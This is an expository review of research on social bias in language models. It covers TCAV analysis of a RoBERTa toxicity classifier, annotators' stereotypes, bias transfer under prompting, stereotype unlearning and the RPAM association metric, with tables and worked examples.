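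The fall in false positives may also not fully carry over to real comments, because the classifier was trained and tested on templates. If the split was random, the classifier had already seen almost every test sentence with other identity terms, so a larger model may do better partly because it memorises the templates. The rates are also imprecise. With 50 equally common terms, the test set has only about 110 harmless sentences per term, so each wrongly flagged sentence adds 0.9 percentage points to that term's rate.

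### Bias over the course of training

Ali and colleagues pretrained all twelve models very little, for 8,000 steps each. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026) examined published BERT models for which 20,000 steps were only 1% of the training. If each step covered a similar amount of text, the twelve models had 0.4% as much training as the published ones.

Their results may depend on stopping training this early. Ali and colleagues saved each model every 900 steps and found that negative sentiment generally grew during training, except in the models trained on Wikipedia, where it stayed low and roughly constant. Longer training could therefore widen the difference between models trained on the two sources of text.

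The ranking of groups may change too. Van der Wal trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on 90 million words of Wikipedia and tracked its gender associations for 54 occupations. Early in the first pass through the text, a word's frequency predicted its bias score better than how often it appeared near gendered words. "Nurse", which appeared 783 times, became associated with women sooner than "receptionist", which appeared 66 times. Van der Wal suggests that the associations of rare words may still be at an early stage even in much larger models. Many identity terms are rare, so "elderly", "deaf" and "Muslim" might not have had the most negative completions in a fully trained BERT.

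Van der Wal also tested whether the bias in an occupation's word embedding predicts bias in whole sentences. The sentence measure compares how similar "A janitor is playing the guitar" is to the same sentence about a man and to the same sentence about a woman. The table gives the rank correlations between the two measures.

| Model | Early in training | Later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
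| LSTM | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Pythia, a text generator | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The first column shows each model about 1% of the way through training, and the second shows it between 2% and 10%. An association score can thus predict another bias well at one point in training and poorly at another. With only about 50 occupations, BERT's drop from 0.55 to 0.34 could be due to chance. BERT's sentence scores also come from the [CLS] vector, which means little before fine-tuning. None of these models was a fine-tuned classifier, so the correlations are between two measures of the pretrained model.

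Models that perform better overall do not always have smaller gaps between groups. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights at successive points in training, asking whether a person in a WinoBias sentence was male, female or of unspecified gender. The paper measured how far the model's probabilities were from the correct answer, separately for men and women. After about 80,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model kept improving on "male" but not on "female". Stopping training at that point would have reduced the gap between the two from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a general word-prediction test by only 1.7%.

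This is consistent with the arithmetic above, which limits the gaps only when errors on the task itself are rare. The model was getting better at predicting words in general but still made many errors about gender. The larger Pythia model was also more likely than one with 160 million weights to assume a gender the sentence did not specify, which resembles the rise in negative sentiment with size. However, Patel and colleagues followed only one training run of each model. Their five repetitions changed only the order of the answer options, so the sudden change at 80,000 steps might not recur in another run.

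### Newer encoders

Encoders have improved since BERT, but research on their biases is still sparse. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced Ettin, a set of paired encoders and text generators with 17 million to 1 billion weights. On WinoGender, a test of pronouns and occupations, the encoders predicted gender-neutral pronouns more often than the generators, but both kinds of model were biased towards male pronouns. Comparing such pairs could separate the effects of model type and size, much as comparing the twelve BERT models separates the effects of size and training text.

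*IndiCASA* (2025) tested ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, on sentences about Indian social groups. Before fine-tuning, the cosine similarities of its embeddings were almost the same for sentence pairs that should be close and pairs that should be far apart. The average difference was 0.0031 overall and 0.00008 for religion. ModernBERT may still encode stereotypes, because a trained probe can often find information that cosine similarity misses. But with differences this small, a test built on raw similarities might detect little in this encoder, whatever a classifier later learns from it. Neither result concerns false toxicity flags.

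## How a toxicity classifier uses sentiment

The studies above mostly compare an encoder's associations with the errors of a finished classifier. They don't explain how the classifier makes those errors. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) looks inside a toxicity classifier to see whether negative and positive statements affect its scores in the same way for every group.

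The classifier is a version of RoBERTa that Unitary fine-tuned on more than 1.8 million comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Besides overall toxicity, it scores comments for insults, identity attacks, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit content. It is still in use, and its model page, Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, lists 74,822 downloads in one month. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* explains how the company tried to reduce identity bias. Unitary gave more weight in training to the toxicity labels of comments that mention an identity, and also trained the model to predict which of nine groups a comment mentions. The nine include women, gay people, Muslims and Black people, but not trans people, immigrants or people with physical disabilities.

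### From adjectives to a sensitivity score

The method is called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed it for images, to measure for example how much stripes matter when a classifier recognises a zebra. They learned each concept vector with a linear classifier, whereas Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged examples. Their version has five steps:

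1. Take adjectives from a lexicon in which people rated words from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Divide them into five levels, from very negative (−0.75 or below) to very positive (0.75 or above), and keep 100 common adjectives per level that can describe people.
2. Put each adjective into the sentence "They are …" and compute the classifier's embedding of the sentence.
3. Average the embeddings r₁ to r₅₀ of 50 randomly chosen sentences from one level, which gives the concept vector v = (r₁ + … + r₅₀) / 50.
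4. For each of 1,000 random tweets, calculate whether the score for a class, such as toxicity, rises when the tweet's embedding moves slightly in the direction of v.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100 concept vectors and average the results.

Step 4 uses a directional derivative. If h(r) is the class score before its conversion to a probability, and r is the embedding of tweet x, the sensitivity is

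S(x) = limit of [h(r + εv) − h(r)] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(r) · v.

The gradient ∇h(r) lists how fast the class score rises with each number in the embedding. The TCAV score is then

(number of tweets with S(x) > 0) / (number of tweets).

In an invented example with two dimensions, three negative sentences have the embeddings (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2), so the concept vector is (2, 2). The table shows four tweets.

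| Tweet | Gradient of the toxicity score | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.6) | −1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the first tweet's sensitivity were 0.001 or 100, because only the sign counts. A high score means the concept raises toxicity in most contexts, but the rise may be tiny.

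### Sentiment without a named group

With very negative adjectives, the classifier's TCAV score was 0.87 for toxicity and 0.92 for insults. With moderately negative adjectives, the scores were 0.47 and 0.77. With neutral and positive adjectives, the scores were zero for every class. Sentiment had little effect on the other four classes, which makes sense because a threat or an obscenity is recognisable by other features.

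Nejadgholi and colleagues checked these results by adding the template sentences to real tweets. Very negative sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, and very positive ones lowered it by 0.01. For example, "I saw these people" had a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible" raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful" left it at 0.01.

It is reasonable for the classifier to treat negative sentiment as a clue to toxicity, though some negative sentences, such as "Muslims are grieving", are not toxic.

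### Sentiment about a named group

The team then replaced "They" with the names of seven groups, and with "These people" and "These things" as baselines. The table gives the TCAV scores for toxicity.

| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
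| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neutral statements about trans people, immigrants, Muslims, Black people and gay people raised the classifier's toxicity score in most contexts. Positive statements about Muslims, Black people and gay people did too. A sentence like "Black people are wonderful" therefore tends to raise a comment's score, whereas "These people are wonderful" does not.

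The pattern for identity attacks was similar, with scores of 0.97 or more for gay people, Black people and Muslims even when the adjective was very positive. Neutral statements about women scored 0.98 for identity attacks but only 0.24 for toxicity. Insult scores followed sentiment more closely. Positive statements scored zero for every group except Black people, for whom the score was 0.14.

Two classes each responded to only one group. Statements about gay people raised the score for sexually explicit content at every level of sentiment, with TCAV scores from 0.73 to 0.88, the highest being for neutral adjectives. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that negative sentiment raised the threat score only for Muslims, with TCAV scores of 0.33 for very negative adjectives and 0.32 for negative ones, compared with 0.20 for neutral ones. This is one of the few signs of an association with violence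 in a fine-tuned text classifier. However, the threat label marks comments that threaten someone, so the classifier may have learned the association from comments that threaten Muslims rather than from comments that portray them as dangerous.

Disabled people are the exception in the other direction, since negative statements about them barely registered as toxic and none of the five levels raised the score for identity attacks. A classifier with this pattern is likely to miss abuse of disabled people. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how AI systems and disabled people rated ableist comments, and it also found that the systems underestimated toxicity. The problem may depend on the exact term, though, since Perspective gave the harmless sentence "I am a deaf person" a fairly high toxicity score.

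Positive statements raised the toxicity score for three of the seven groups, all of which were among the four covered by Unitary's bias reduction. Positive statements about the groups it left out did not raise that score, although those about immigrants had a TCAV score of 0.74 for identity attacks. Learning to predict which group a comment mentions may have made the nine groups more prominent in the embeddings, where they could then affect the toxicity score. Alternatively, the bias may have been even worse without the extra training. Unitary chose the nine groups because they had the most examples, and groups that people often discuss online may also attract more abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues did not test the classifier without the bias reduction, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

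### Fair outcomes and a fair process

Most tests of bias measure outcomes, such as whether false positive rates are equal across groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues argue that the process should also be fair, meaning that a classifier should not ignore a feature for some groups and rely heavily on it for others. They compare this uneven weighting to the plaintiffs' claim in a lawsuit against Harvard that the university gave less weight to Asian American applicants' achievements than to white applicants'.

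A classifier can pass a test of outcomes even if its process is unfair, because the test covers only the comments in it. Unitary tuned its model on a metric built from AUCs, which measure how reliably toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. Suppose harmless comments score 0.02 if they mention no group and 0.20 if they contain "gay", while all toxic comments score 0.90. Every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so all the AUCs are perfect. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is also zero for both kinds of harmless comment.

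The word "gay" has nevertheless multiplied the odds of toxicity by about 12. If it has the same effect on a harmless but gloomy comment that would otherwise score 0.10, the comment scores 0.58, and the classifier flags it. If the test data contain no gloomy comments about gay people, nobody will notice the problem until the classifier is in use.

A classifier can apply the same rule to every group and still produce unfair outcomes. For example, it might flag every comment that contains a very negative adjective, regardless of whom the comment is about. If such adjectives occur in 5% of harmless comments about Canadians and 20% of harmless comments about Muslims, because more of the comments about Muslims describe discrimination, the false positive rates for the two groups are 5% and 20%.

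It is less clear whether Unitary's classifier had fair outcomes. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite its score of 93.74 out of 100 in the Jigsaw competition. The score combines overall performance with the AUCs for nine groups, so it does not show whether false positive rates were equal across those groups.

A later test by some of the same researchers suggests that the classifier performs poorly on comments that object to hate. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) gave this classifier and two others 140 hateful sentences, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 sentences that object to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds. People who object to abuse therefore risk being silenced along with the abusers.

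### What a score of zero means

The scores of zero are harder to interpret than the high scores. In the original method, a random direction should raise the class score for about half of the inputs, so Kim and colleagues tested whether a TCAV score differs from 0.5. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) therefore interpret 0.5 as no consistent effect and a low score as a strong negative effect. But in Unitary's classifier, concept vectors made from random tweets scored zero for every class.

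The likely reason is that Nejadgholi and colleagues averaged the examples without subtracting the average of ordinary text. Their concept vector is the sum of two parts,

v = (average of random text) + (difference between the concept and random text),

and the sensitivity is the sum of the sensitivities to each part. Moving towards random text apparently lowers the toxicity score almost everywhere. If it contributes −0.3 and the concept itself contributes 0.2, the total is −0.1, which counts as no sensitivity even though the concept makes the text more toxic than usual.

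In one of their own checks, Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive adjectives into a single concept. Adding the concept's sentences to tweets raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, nearly as much as moderately negative sentences did (0.12), yet the TCAV score was only 0.01. They conclude that TCAV detects whether a concept is coherent, but the missing subtraction would also produce this low score.

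This weakens any claim that a group with a score of zero is safe from false flags, but it strengthens the finding for gay and Black people, because positive statements about them raised the toxicity score despite the downward pull. Comparisons between groups remain informative, since the random part of the vector affects every group.

The team had a reason to average: *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, notes that vectors learned with a linear classifier depended so much on the choice of random texts that the results were not reproducible. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the problem for images, tables and text, including a BERT classifier of film reviews with positive and negative adjectives as concepts. They proved that the variance of a learned vector shrinks in proportion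 to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score may still be unstable, because sensitivities near zero can change sign with the slightest change in the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several runs.

The 2023 study went back to learned vectors and did not find the clear sensitivity to negative adjectives that the earlier study had found in Unitary's classifier. With words for disgust, anger, sadness and fear in the same "They are …" template, the TCAV scores were between 0.19 and 0.48, and none differed significantly from those of random concepts. The words also came from a different lexicon, so the change in method may not be the only reason the results differ.

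That study also introduced a score that takes size into account:

(sum of S(x) over inputs where S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs).

In the four-tweet example, the sensitivity score is (1.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4. Of the three classifiers, the one trained on offensive tweets had the highest score and was the least able to tell abusive from harmless sentences with negative words. The scores put the other two in the wrong order, since the classifier with the higher score was slightly better at telling the sentences apart for all four emotions. A sensitivity score can therefore reveal a large problem but is a poor guide to small differences, and three classifiers are too few to conclude more.

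Disgust and anger influenced the classifier more than sadness and fear did in nearly every comparison. This is relevant to the difference between accusation and suffering, because words for disgust usually condemn the people they describe, while words for sadness often express sympathy. It is also unclear what the "very negative" vector represents, because the adjectives with the worst ratings are often insults, and the classifier may be responding to insults rather than to negative sentiment itself.

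Studies of images show that such confusions arise easily. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) found that a vector learned for one concept can also encode others that tend to appear with it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) tested whether a skin cancer classifier relied on the presence of a microscope lens in the picture, although the classifier had never seen such a lens in training. A linear probe gave the lens a higher importance score the more often it appeared with melanoma in the test images. Template sentences reduce this risk because the researcher controls everything except the adjective, but they cannot separate meanings that the adjective combines.

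The template is also a limitation. Nejadgholi and colleagues used only sentences of the form "[group] are [adjective]", which people often use to generalise about groups. The results might differ for a sentence about one person, such as "My gay neighbour is wonderful". The team also did not report how much statements about named groups raised the probability of toxicity. A derivative describes an infinitely small step, so even a score of 0.99 does not show that any comment would cross the threshold.

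### Annotators' stereotypes

A classifier can learn to treat groups differently even if its encoder has no biased associations, because the people who label its training examples have stereotypes. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, using a theory from social psychology in which stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. For example, Americans tend to see disabled people as warm but not competent.

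The team asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women. The participants then decided which of 56 posts from the social network Gab were hate speech. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, participants labeled 3% more posts about the group as hate speech, or about 23% more across the whole scale. Their odds of disagreeing with other participants were also about 25% lower per point. Warmth made no significant difference.

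If annotators overlook abuse of groups they consider incompetent, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to overlook it too. This could explain why Unitary's classifier barely reacted to negative statements about disabled people. It would not explain why positive statements about gay and Black people raised the toxicity score, because that would require annotators to label too many comments about these groups as toxic.

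Trained annotators showed a different pattern. When 18 research assistants labelled 27,665 Gab posts, they were less likely to label a post as hateful if it was about a group stereotyped as competent. The researchers suggest that trained annotators concentrate on the usual targets of hate. Posts about groups seen as competent may also have been less hateful, but this can't be checked because the only labels come from the annotators.

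Finally, the team fine-tuned BERT 100 times on different parts of this collection and counted its errors. Posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent had more false positives and more false negatives. A one-point increase in a group's perceived competence was associated with about 20% fewer false positives and 10% fewer false negatives. The classifiers were weak, with an average F1 of 0.48.

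This last result is not good evidence that annotators caused the errors, because the team did not measure the annotators' stereotypes. They calculated how close each group's name lies to 192 words for competence and 184 for warmth in GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia. BERT's pretraining text also includes Wikipedia, so the stereotypes could have reached the classifier through pretraining rather than through the annotators' labels. In effect, the experiment shows that an association score predicts false positives across identity terms, much as negative sentiment did for RoBERTa. The survey is stronger evidence about annotators, but no classifier was trained on the participants' labels.

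### Before and after fine-tuning

Nejadgholi and colleagues tested only the finished classifier, so their results do not show whether its bias came from RoBERTa's pretraining, the comments or the people who labelled them. Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019), in *Interpreting Social Respect*, made the closest before-and-after comparison, but it concerns bias reduction rather than pretraining. They applied TCAV to two versions of Perspective. In the first version, toxic and neutral comments about LGBTIQ+ people both had high scores for toxicity. In the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained to be less biased, the two kinds of comment had very different scores. The score for positive statements that LGBTIQ+ people had written about themselves was moderately high in the first version and much lower in the sixth. A classifier's use of identity terms can evidently change a great deal, although the versions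 may have differed in other ways.

Researchers cannot apply TCAV directly to an encoder before fine-tuning, because the encoder has no toxicity score to differentiate. They could instead freeze RoBERTa's weights and train only a small classifier on top, using comments in which each group appears as often in toxic examples as in harmless ones. If positive statements about gay people still raised the toxicity score, pretraining would probably be the cause.

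The researcher would then fine-tune the whole model on ordinary comments and measure again. If a group's score was high both times, the bias could have passed from the encoder to the classifier. If the score rose from low to high, fine-tuning created the bias, and if it fell from high to low, fine-tuning removed it. The researcher could also compute RoBERTa's negative sentiment score for the same groups to see whether that simpler measure could have predicted the result.

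Such a study would need more than one classifier and more than seven groups. Across more than a dozen pretrained models, *Your fairness may vary* (2022) found that the fairness of toxicity classifiers can vary more than their accuracy when only the random starting point of training changes. With only seven groups, a correlation between the scores before and after fine-tuning would have to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant.

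## Models that classify by prompt

A large generative model can classify comments without any fine-tuning. The developer writes an instruction such as "Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no", adds the comment and reads the answer. In zero-shot prompting the model gets only the instruction, and in few-shot prompting it also gets some solved examples. Fine-tuning on labelled comments can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. Both kinds of prompting leave the weights unchanged, so a biased association should be more likely to reach the output.

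Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Bias after Prompting* and found correlations of 0.94 or more for gender. The same seven researchers, with Mackraz as first author, had studied the question in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating gender bias transfer between pre-trained and prompt-adapted language models*.

### The same test with and without an instruction

Unlike many earlier studies, the Apple team used a single measure at both levels. The models had to say which of two occupations the pronoun refers to in each of the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias. In half of the sentences the grammar leaves this open. For each of 40 occupations, the team calculated

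selection bias = (how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is "he") − (how often it does when the pronoun is "she").

If a model picks "nurse" in 30% of the sentences with "he" and 80% of those with "she", its selection bias for that occupation is −50 percentage points. The model's overall score is the average size of this bias across all occupations, ignoring the signs.

For the upstream measurement, the team gave the model no instruction and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two occupations as continuations of the text. Downstream, the model answered a multiple-choice question, with or without three solved examples. The last column gives the correlation between upstream and downstream bias across occupations.

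| Model | Bias without instruction | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Correlation, zero-shot / few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

The paper reports zero-shot results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that are identical to two decimal places, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

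The pattern of the model's bias carries over to the task more than the amount does. A correlation near 1 means that the same occupations lean the same way and in similar proportions, but the bias can still be smaller than before. On the sentences with only one correct reading, the bias of Llama 3 8B fell from 27.7 points without an instruction to 7.3 with one.

The correlations also compare occupations within one model, so they are little help in choosing a model. Llama 3 70B had the lowest bias before and after prompting, but the order of the other three changed. Llama 3 8B had the highest bias of the four without an instruction and the second lowest with three examples.

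The two measurements use the same sentences and the same pairs of answers and differ only in the wording around them, so a high correlation is partly a sign that the measurement is reliable. It is less surprising than a correlation between, say, the words a model puts in a blank and its false toxicity flags.

Examples changed the size of the bias more than its pattern. When Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 solved examples, some confirming gender stereotypes and some contradicting them, the correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.97. The bias was 30.6 points with 100 examples that confirmed stereotypes and 20.6 with 100 that contradicted them. It fell to 15.1 when the contradicting examples came mostly from the occupations with the strongest bias.

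Asking the model to reason step by step left the correlation at 0.98. The team writes that this made the model fairer overall than other kinds of prompting, but their table shows more bias than with zero-shot prompting (34.4 points compared with 27.8).

### Age, religion and other groups

The team repeated the test with Llama 3 8B on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. The questions used here give enough information to answer correctly. Of the times the model selects a group, the bias score is the share that answer negative questions, such as who was rude, so 0.5 is neutral.

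| Category | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The correlation for age is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the category has only two groups, old and not old. The five runs of the prompt give ten points, but the upstream score does not vary between runs, so those points have only two upstream values between them. The correlation will be close to 1 or −1 whenever the two groups' downstream scores differ by more than the random variation between runs. The figure for age therefore shows only that the direction of the bias stayed the same.

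Religion and sexual orientation matter more for toxicity classifiers, and their zero-shot correlations are moderate. The team published only the categories with conclusive results, which do not include race or disability.

### Prompts against bias

The team tested whether instructions could suppress the bias even if it comes from the model. Asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality or avoid stereotypes lowered its bias by at most two points compared with the ordinary zero-shot prompt. Asking it to reconsider its answer for signs of bias slightly increased the bias.

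Two other methods had larger effects. One replaces the original terms with neutral placeholders, has the model reason about that version, and then asks the question again with the original terms. The other puts a reversed stereotype before the question, such as "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women". Each cell gives the bias and, in brackets, its correlation with upstream bias.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype |
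|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 (0.98) | 5.7 (0.69) | 18.1 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 (0.94) | 6.0 (0.88) | 29.0 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 (0.97) | 18.0 (0.93) | 15.5 (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 (0.98) | 16.4 (0.95) | 15.9 (−0.56) |

Sivakumar and colleagues judge these methods mainly by the correlation and conclude that none of them reliably stops bias from transferring. However, the placeholders reduced the size of the bias by 36% to 80% in all four models, even where the correlation hardly changed. In Llama 3 70B, the reversed stereotype nearly tripled the bias and made it favour the other gender, although the change in correlation from 0.94 to −0.80 might look like success.

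A falling correlation can also mean that the model has stopped doing the task well. On the BBQ questions about sexual orientation, a prompt that assigned the model a role and made it reflect on its answer lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.02, but it also lowered accuracy from 92% to 54%.

### Unlearning stereotypes before a decision

The Apple team makes no causal claim. They reduced the upstream bias of Mistral 7B from 34 to 27 points by replacing the output of 10 of its 1,024 attention heads (components that relate words to each other) with an average value, but they did not report whether the model's answers to prompts became fairer.

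In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025, revised 2026), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues changed the stereotypical associations in three small generative models and then measured the models' decisions. To measure the associations, they asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". Before the change, Llama 3.1 8B gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 78% and the opposite answer 22%, a gap of 56 percentage points.

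The team then trained each model to minimise

−λ₁ L_stereotype + λ₂ L_opposite + λ₃ (p_stereotype − p_opposite)² + λ₄ L_change.

L_stereotype and L_opposite are the negative logarithms of the two answers' probabilities. The minus sign before the first term means that it makes the stereotypical answer less likely, while the second term makes the opposite answer more likely. The squared term pulls the two probabilities together, and L_change penalises the model for changing its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The λs set the weight of each term. An older method without the squared term overcorrected Gemma 2 and Phi-3, which gave the opposite answer at least 99% of the probability.

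For the decisions, the team turned rows of tabular data into text ("sex is Male. age is 31") and fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk. The table shows the association gap and the equalised odds gap, each before and after unlearning. The equalised odds gap is the difference between women and men in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates.

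| Model | Association gap | Employment | Income | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

The equalised odds gap shrank in eight of nine cases. The team reports a p-value of 0.02, which is the chance of eight or more improvements if unlearning had no effect and each case were an independent coin toss. However, the cases are not independent, because they share three models and three datasets. With two other fairness measures included, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. Accuracy was practically unchanged or slightly better for employment and income. The gains were similar when the team froze the models and trained only a simple classifier on their embeddings.

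These results are better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, and they differ from those for projection debiasing, which did not make RoBERTa's occupation classifier fairer. However, while unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the association gap, it removed only 4% to 11% of the equalised odds gap on the two large datasets, so most of the unfairness must have had other sources, such as the labelled examples. The changes for credit risk were larger and less consistent, but that dataset has only 1,000 people. The study also had no control in which a model received the same amount of extra training on something unrelated to gender, so part of the improvement may not come from unlearning stereotypes.

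Arzaghi and colleagues tried having models decide by prompt alone, but the models were too inaccurate for the study to show what happens in that case. Phi-3 predicted credit risk correctly for only 30% of people. Its equalised odds gap was zero, apparently because it gave everyone the same answer.

### RPAM

Neither study offers an association score that a developer could apply to any group and concept. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) propose the Relative Probability Association Metric, which is such a score for generative models. They argue that it predicts a model's behaviour and that earlier scores do not.

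RPAM puts a target word into a neutral prompt, such as "These words are associated: sunset and", and looks at the scores the model gives to a fixed list of attribute words as the next word. If z(v, t) is the score of attribute word v after target t, then

p(v, t) = e^z(v, t) / (sum of e^z(u, t) over all attribute words u in the list).

This applies the softmax function to the list rather than, as usual, to the model's whole vocabulary, so the result is the word's share of the probability that the model assigns to the list. To measure pleasantness, the team subtracts the average share of WEAT's 25 unpleasant words from that of its 25 pleasant words.

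An invented example with two words of each kind shows why the normalisation matters.

| Attribute word | Probability after "birthday" | Share | Probability after "sunset" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.6% | 0.60 | 0.050% | 0.50 |
| peace | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.040% | 0.40 |
| poison | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| jail | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| Pleasant average − unpleasant average | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.040% | 0.40 |

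"Birthday" is far more pleasant than "sunset" by the raw probabilities, but only because the model is more likely to follow it with any of the four words. "Sunset" is more pleasant by the shares. In GPT-2, the correlation between the score and people's ratings of words was 0.85 with normalisation and 0.02 without it. However, a share doesn't measure how likely the model is to use any of the words, so an identity term could get an extreme score from words that the model would practically never produce after it.

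Hodel and colleagues compared RPAM with the outputs of three models:

- Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five. One answer was unusable, and across the rest the rank correlation with RPAM was 0.73.
- Mistral-7B labelled 804 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The F1 between these labels and RPAM's was 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5.
- A version of GPT-2 labelled 856 such sentences, with an F1 of 0.92.

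These are strong results for an association score, but a prediction of biased behaviour needs more. A good model rates "love" as pleasant because it is pleasant, and a good association score will agree. People's ratings in fact matched the outputs of Mistral-7B-Instruct better than RPAM did, with a correlation of 0.89. RPAM's own correlation with people's ratings was 0.70. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how well RPAM predicts the model's ratings once the human ratings are taken into account:

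(0.73 − 0.70 × 0.89) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.89²)] ≈ 0.33.

RPAM contains some information about this model, but most of the 0.73 reflects the shared meanings of words. Human labels were again the better predictor of the labels that Mistral-7B gave to film reviews (0.93 against 0.74).

Another reason for GPT-2's high F1 is that this version had already been fine-tuned on the same collection of film reviews. The team computed RPAM on the fine-tuned model, so the score measures what the model had learned from the task and could not have served as a warning before fine-tuning.

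None of the three tests concerns social groups. RPAM reproduced all ten original WEAT results in each model, including more pleasant associations with European American than African American names, but the team compared these results only with human biases, not with the models' behaviour. The tests also used the same words and sentences at both levels, so they do not show that a score from one set of texts predicts behaviour on another. The models are old (GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Mistral 7B from 2023), and the team chose the prompt wording by trying prompts on GPT-2 with some of the same data. A proper test would compare RPAM scores for a list of identity terms with the false positive rates of a prompted toxicity classifier on harmless comments.

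### Asking a model for its associations

RPAM needs the model's probabilities, which companies often do not disclose. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore measured associations through ordinary prompts. They gave a model a list of words in random order and asked it to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each one. For gender and science the score is

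(share of humanities among the subjects given to "girl") + (share of sciences among those given to "boy") − 1.

The score is 0 for a balanced assignment and 1 for a completely stereotypical one. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to each gender. Five of the seven for "girl" were humanities and five of the seven for "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, it chose "white" for all eight pleasant words and "black" for all eight unpleasant ones, so the score was 1.

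The team tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19 of them. Associations of "black" with guilt and weapons were among the strongest. This is rare evidence of crime-related associations in models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice. But the models associated gay people with positive words, whereas RoBERTa completes sentences about them with negative ones.

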